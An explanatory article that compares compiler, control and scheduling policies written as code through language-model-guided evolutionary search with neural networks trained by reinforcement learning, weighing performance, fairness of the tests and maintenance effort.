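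The EU's AI Act covers more than aviation, but only systems that meet its definition of AI, which requires that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A trained neural policy clearly fits. Lawyers could reasonably argue either side for an evolved rule. It only carries out fixed instructions once it is in service, and the act's introductory text excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined. But an evolved rule comes partly from an automated search, and under the same text, inference can take place while a system is being built. A company therefore shouldn't assume that the act doesn't apply just because it ships code instead of weights. The strictest duties are for high-risk uses, so the answer matters much more for a controller in a power grid than for a rule that manages a web cache.

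## How do the two compare on the same job, in performance and upkeep?

Google has tried both a neural network and evolved code for the same decision in LLVM, an open-source compiler. The network was already in production when the Magellan project used AlphaEvolve to write C++ code that could replace it. The two performed about equally well, although the test conditions favored the code.

### Inlining to make programs smaller

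The job is to decide whether to inline a function to make a program smaller. Copying a function into every place that calls it usually adds code, but it can also let the compiler delete some. *MLGO* (Qian and Trofin, 2022) gives the example of a function `foo` that calls `bar`, which calls `baz`. The compiler can reduce this code to one short function, but only if it inlines both calls. A real program has thousands of functions, and each decision changes the code that later decisions depend on.

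LLVM's engineers had written an inlining rule by hand, and it became harder to improve over the years. Google therefore trained a network with reinforcement learning on an internal software package of about 30,000 modules. According to Qian and Trofin, the network made other software 3% to 7% smaller. Google used it for the Fuchsia operating system, and later for Chrome on phones.

Magellan's search began with a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, its best program made Google's search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's handwritten rule did. Chen, Novikov and colleagues then compared evolved code with the network on more than ten production programs. On average, the code made them 8.79% smaller than the handwritten rule did, and the network made them 8.52% smaller.

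Another test compared both policies on four versions of the search application, taken a month apart. The evolved code saved between 5.75% and 5.95% each time, slightly more than the network.

### Was the comparison fair?

The network was about two years old, and Chen and colleagues said in an October 2025 talk that they had not retrained it. The compiler and Google's software had both changed in the meantime, which probably put the network at a disadvantage.

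A better training method can change the result by more than the 0.27 points that separated the two policies. *Scalable self-improvement for compiler optimization* (Marinov and Agarwal, 2024) describes a method that made a search application about 1% smaller than an earlier inlining network had. The network in Magellan's comparison had already received similar training, but on older software.

The two policies also learned from different measurements. Magellan scored each candidate on the size of the finished program, which is what Google wants to reduce. The network's training used the size of separately compiled pieces, before the compiler joined them. Some of the code's advantage may therefore come from the better measurement, which a network could in principle use too.

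The evolved code had more information than the network. The network received 38 measurements of each call and its surroundings, while the code could query any part of the compiler. On the search application, the unrestricted code saved 5.75%, but Magellan saved only 4.27% when limited to the same 38 measurements. The network came close to 5.75%, so it probably did better than code with equal information.

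This comparison shows that Google could switch to readable code for this decision without making its programs larger, but not that the code would beat a newly trained network. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear which properties, if any, make their approach competitive with neural policies.

Their paper describes the network as "currently-used" and doesn't report that the evolved rule has replaced it. Google DeepMind's 2026 progress report says that AlphaEvolve provided insights for compiler strategies that cut software's storage needs by nearly 9%, but it doesn't say whether the evolved rule itself is in use.

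### What the evolved rule does

The rule makes most of its decisions in four steps:

1. Inline any function with fewer than 10 instructions.
2. Inline a function with up to 150 instructions if only one place in the program uses it.
3. Inline a somewhat larger range of functions if they never write to memory.
4. For everything else, compare the function's weighted size with a threshold, and inline it if the size is lower.

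The weighted size counts calls and branches as 3, memory operations and some arithmetic as 2, and other instructions as 1. The threshold starts at 25 and rises by 7 for each argument, plus another 10 if the argument is a constant.

A hypothetical function has 40 instructions, of which 5 count as 3, 15 count as 2 and 20 count as 1, for a weighted size of 65. If it writes to memory, has several callers and receives two arguments, one of them constant, the threshold is 25 + 14 + 10 = 49. Because 65 exceeds 49, the rule does not inline the call. If the function had only one caller, the second step would inline it regardless of the threshold.

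Chen and colleagues say the rule succeeds because it inlines readily, whereas LLVM's handwritten rule is mostly designed to limit code growth. When a function has a single caller, inlining removes both the call and the separate copy of the function. When a function only reads memory, the compiler can often delete much of its code after inlining. An engineer can check each part of this explanation against the program, which is the benefit claimed for readable code.

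However, their explanation of the 7 points per argument is misleading. They describe the points as a bonus for arguments whose type exactly matches what the function expects, which suggests that the code will simplify well. But LLVM identifies the called function at this point only if the types match, so every declared argument gets the bonus, and the rule's adjustments for mismatched types can never apply. A separate bonus for undefined values can't apply either, because LLVM already counts those values as constants.

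Three of the rule's 17 named constants therefore have no effect. An engineer could spend hours tuning them and would need to know LLVM well to see why nothing changed.

#### Is shorter code easier to maintain?

The evolved rule has 143 lines of working code, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's handwritten rule. That gives a maintainer less to read, but the evolved rule only has to reduce size, while the handwritten one has to serve many kinds of software and balance size against speed. Chen and colleagues warn against equating compactness with general maintainability, and say a policy with the same scope as the handwritten one might not be as short.

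Another Magellan experiment searched for a policy for register allocation, in which the compiler decides which values to keep in the processor's small set of fast storage slots. The policy gives each value a priority, and the compiler handles high-priority values first. The search ended with the shortest possible policy, which gives every value the same priority, so the compiler handles them in the order they arrive.

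On a large search workload, this constant was 0.15% slower than the handwritten priorities, which Chen and colleagues count as matching them. The constant is easy to understand, and its result suggests that the elaborate handwritten priorities added little on this workload. But the results now depend on the order of arrival, which another part of the compiler determines, so a later change to that part could reduce performance even if the policy stays the same.

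### Landing, driving and scheduling

Researchers have also compared programs with networks on control and scheduling tasks. The networks were usually trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

#### A lander that fails badly

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved a policy for LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing task. Their best program has 59 lines and uses different rules at high, middle and low altitude. The PPO network has about 10,000 weights. Both methods used about a million simulated steps.

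The program landed successfully 70% of the time and the network 60%, but the program's average reward was 144, compared with 214 for the network. Guo and colleagues conclude that the evolved code is more reliable on safety-critical measures, although its lower average reward suggests otherwise.

A landing counts as a success if it scores at least 200 points. The program's successes contributed at least 0.7 × 200 = 140 points to its average of 144, so its failures averaged at most 12 points. As a made-up example, suppose successful landings averaged 250 points for both policies. The program's failures would then average about −105 points, and the network's about 160. Because a crash costs 100 points, the program's failures would mostly be crashes, while the network's would mostly be clumsy or wasteful landings.

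Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their evolved policies tend to either succeed decisively or fail completely. An operator who cares most about avoiding crashes might prefer the network despite its lower success rate.

The difference in success rates may also be due to chance. The search scored each program on 10 landings, and if the published rates come from equally small tests, 70% and 60% differ by one landing. Shorter searches with the same method averaged a 40% success rate over five runs.

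#### A closer result over repeated runs

*Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because the researchers repeated each experiment five times and tested the policies on new cases. They gave the proposer images of each program's behavior as well as its score, so it could identify particular mistakes. A lander score above 1 means the policy landed safely every time, and a driving score of 100 means it completed every track.

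| Task | Evolved code | PPO network |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, training cases | 1.090 | 1.032 |
| Lunar lander, new cases | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Car racing, training tracks | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| Car racing, new tracks | 96.4 | 94.5 |

The code did better than the neural network on the lander's training cases but worse on new ones, and the reverse happened in car racing. Neither has a clear advantage in performance on these two tasks. For car racing, the search for code took about six and a half hours, while training the network took more than 32. Using the language model cost about $0.42.

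The code also had a head start because its search began with a working policy, which scored 0.629 on the lander's training cases, while the network started from random weights. Without the starting policy, the same language model reached only 0.667 on the lander. A newer model reached 1.013 without it, so the dependence on a starting policy may shrink as models improve.

#### Scheduling a factory

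The factory scheduler that Hu, Zhang and Baier built without a language model allows a fairly close comparison, because its programs and a PPO network chose among the same five standard rules. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' schedules were 1.02% longer than the best known ones, and the network's were 7.06% longer. Finding a program took about 22 minutes on average across that set of benchmarks, while training the network took 77 minutes.

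Part of the programs' advantage comes from how they are trained. The only reward is the length of the finished schedule, so it is hard to tell with PPO which of thousands of earlier decisions helped. The program search avoids this problem because it only compares whole schedules.

Networks that don't have to choose among the five rules can do better. One that generates and improves complete schedules beat the programs on 12 of 16 groups of problems, although it did worse on the largest. Hu, Zhang and Baier also searched for a new program for each individual problem, so their results don't show how well one fixed program would handle next week's orders.

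### When better training removes the difference

Some researchers have argued that programs work better than networks in new situations, which would be a safety advantage. In 2018, Verma and colleagues tested their readable racing programs and neural networks on tracks not used in training, and the programs finished while the networks crashed.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs finished new tracks because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with half the reward for speed and the same penalties for drifting off course. The table lists lap times in minutes and seconds and the share of these networks that finished each new track.

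| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

Most of the cautious networks could drive on unfamiliar tracks, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program there. The original networks had crashed largely because their reward encouraged them to drive too fast. Training was still unreliable, since only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to complete G-Track-1 and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. The percentages in the table cover only the networks that learned their training track.

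Inputs can have the same effect as rewards. In a set of grid puzzles, earlier networks took the whole grid as input and failed when it grew to 100 by 100 squares, while programs took only the squares next to the agent. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view, plus its own previous action, and it got a perfect score on four of the five large puzzles, compared with two for the programs.

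A program may do well because it has a narrow set of inputs or a cautious goal, both of which a team can also give a network. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have a real advantage on tasks that need structures such as stacks, which are hard for networks to learn. *EliteTable* (2026), on another system for evolving control programs, also calls for matched comparisons with neural training.

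### Where networks keep an advantage

Networks have their clearest advantage when a policy has to interpret complex images or coordinate many joints. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) reports that rule-based policies can struggle with both, citing Minecraft and a humanoid robot with 29 control dimensions.

Many programs don't have to interpret an image because someone has already done it for them. In the Atari experiments from *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026), the programs received a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Comparing them with a network that has to find the objects itself would be unfair to the network.

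Code can handle simple images, though. The car-racing programs used a standard image-processing library to find the road in images of 96 by 96 pixels. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, had a coding agent write policies for 57 Atari games without training any networks. The agent repeatedly revised its own program using scores, logs and videos, which is not evolutionary search, but the result was also ordinary code.

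The code's median game score was 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two versions of PPO, on a scale where a human player scores 1. For each game, the code's figure uses whichever input gave the better score, the screen or the game's memory. PPO was much stronger on six games, including Road Runner and Video Pinball. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-range planning, the agent's best program mostly replayed a fixed route of 86 steps. Weng can't imagine an agent writing pure Python code that recognizes everyday objects in photographs without a neural network.

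Bodies with many joints can be hard to control even without image input. *Code to Control* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes part of a controller and an optimizer fits the numbers. Its controller for a simulated humanoid scored 473 points, but the body typically ended up 0.44 meters behind where it started. The simulator gave it 512 points for staying upright, more than its whole score. An engineer who saw only the score might think the controller could make the humanoid walk.

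Networks don't always outperform evolved code on hard tasks. In *COvolve* (2026), networks trained with standard methods scored close to zero in the more difficult environments, while evolved code did better. But that code had evolved alongside environments that gradually got harder, and code written directly for the hardest ones also failed. The gradual increase in difficulty may explain the result better than whether the policy was code or a network.

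#### Dividing the work

Hu, Tong and colleagues suggest using a network for perception and code for decisions in complex scenes. *HuGo* (2026) describes a similar division for a humanoid robot. Code written by a language model decides where to stand and reach, and sends commands to a separate low-level policy.

An auditor can read the rules that decide what the robot does next. The neural network that identifies what the robot sees still needs its own tests, because a correct rule produces a bad decision if the network classifies a person as a shadow.

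### Keeping a policy up to date

A policy may perform worse after its environment changes. With an evolved program, an engineer can edit a line, retune the constants or run the search again. These options differ in how much effort they take and how much a reviewer has to check afterward.

#### Editing a line

To make the inlining rule less aggressive, an engineer could lower its limit for single-caller functions from 150 instructions to 100. A colleague can review this change in a minute and reverse it just as quickly. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for video games. When a game changes, a network that controls a character may need retraining, but a designer can edit one rule in a program. The paper adds that bloated programs are harder to edit.

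A small edit to an evolved policy can still have wide effects, because each inlining decision changes the code that later decisions depend on. Engineers therefore have to rebuild large programs and measure them, as they would with a new network. But they can deliberately change one part of an evolved policy's behavior. With a network, they can add an exception around it, such as a ban on inlining very large functions, but they can't easily change how much weight it gives to a constant argument.

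#### Retuning the constants

Retuning takes little work if the constants are easy to change. Ten constants in Magellan's policy for speed are compiler options, so an optimizer can try new values without rebuilding the compiler. In the search for a size policy, adding this kind of tuning let Magellan try 100 candidates in about five hours, and the share of candidates that failed to work fell from over 65% to 13%.

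The constants in the published size rule are hard-coded, so an engineer would first have to make them configurable. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) describes a system that does this automatically for generated controllers, including one for a four-legged robot.

After retuning, a reviewer only has to compare a short list of old and new values. The program's structure stays the same, so any earlier understanding of it remains useful.

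#### Running the search again

A new search takes longer and may not succeed. Magellan's size policy took a day and a half, but its speed policy was much harder to find. One search ended with a rule 2.4% slower than LLVM's handwritten one. A second search, which used a newer language model and started from scratch, still hadn't beaten the handwritten rule after about a week. The newer model succeeded only when Chen and colleagues started the search from the older model's best program, and the final rule was 0.61% faster than the handwritten one.

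This shows that a program that no longer performs well can still be useful as a starting point for the next search. Hu, Tong and colleagues suggest that experts could also correct a program by hand and return it to the search. But a search may change so much of the program that someone has to review it all again.

#### Retraining a network

Google's engineers had to retrain their inlining network whenever the underlying system changed, which Marinov and Agarwal describe as "both costly and unreliable in deployment." They explain that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its reward and needs careful tuning to avoid unstable training.

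They responded by making retraining simpler. Their method compiles every program with several existing policies and records which policy made each program smallest. It then trains a network to copy the best policy's decisions for each program, adds the network to the set and repeats the process, usually 5 to 10 times. The network only has to learn yes-or-no answers from examples, and the method needs far fewer compilations than ordinary reinforcement learning. The work retraining took in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to the work it takes now.

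Networks may also need retraining less often than this account suggests. Qian and Trofin found only slight degradation after three months. After two years, the network in Magellan's comparison still performed almost as well as newly evolved code. The published tests of the evolved code cover four monthly snapshots, so there is a shorter record of how well it holds up over time.

A retrained network is harder to review than retuned code because every weight may have changed and engineers can compare the old and new versions only by their behavior. They might find that the new network produces smaller programs on average, but they can't tell from the weights which kinds of function it now treats differently.

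#### Why readable rules become hard to maintain

Google introduced its inlining network partly because the readable heuristics it replaced were growing more complicated and harder to maintain, according to Qian and Trofin. Magellan proposes to replace that network with code, which Chen and colleagues expect to have nearly the same maintenance properties as code written by people. If they are right, evolved rules could accumulate exceptions over the years as the handwritten ones did.

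Weng describes how a program becomes hard to maintain. Someone adds a rule to fix one case, which breaks another, so someone else adds an exception, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. The number of lines matters less than how much they depend on each other. A 500-line program with separate parts and good tests can be easier to maintain than an 80-line program in which every line affects all the others.

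Weng thinks that coding agents could make such rules practical to maintain, and gives an example from the Atari game Breakout. The agent's policy was stuck at 387 points because the ball was repeating a path that hit no more bricks. The agent found this in a recording and added a small shift in where the paddle met the ball, which raised the score to 507. Further corrections for fast balls and for the last few bricks raised it to 864, the maximum.

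The agent later had to read the game's state from the screen instead of from the game's memory. It replaced the code that located the ball and paddle, kept the rest of the strategy and reached 864 again after seven games. Keeping these parts separate made the code easier to adapt. However, Breakout's rules never change, and the agent could test every correction within minutes. An engineer who changes a data-center scheduler may have to wait weeks for the rare workload that reveals a mistake.

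Production records would be better evidence, but Google DeepMind's progress report doesn't say whether engineers have since edited, replaced or withdrawn any of the evolved heuristics it lists. Magellan's paper measures the length of its code and the size of the programs it produces, but not the hours engineers spend maintaining the code.
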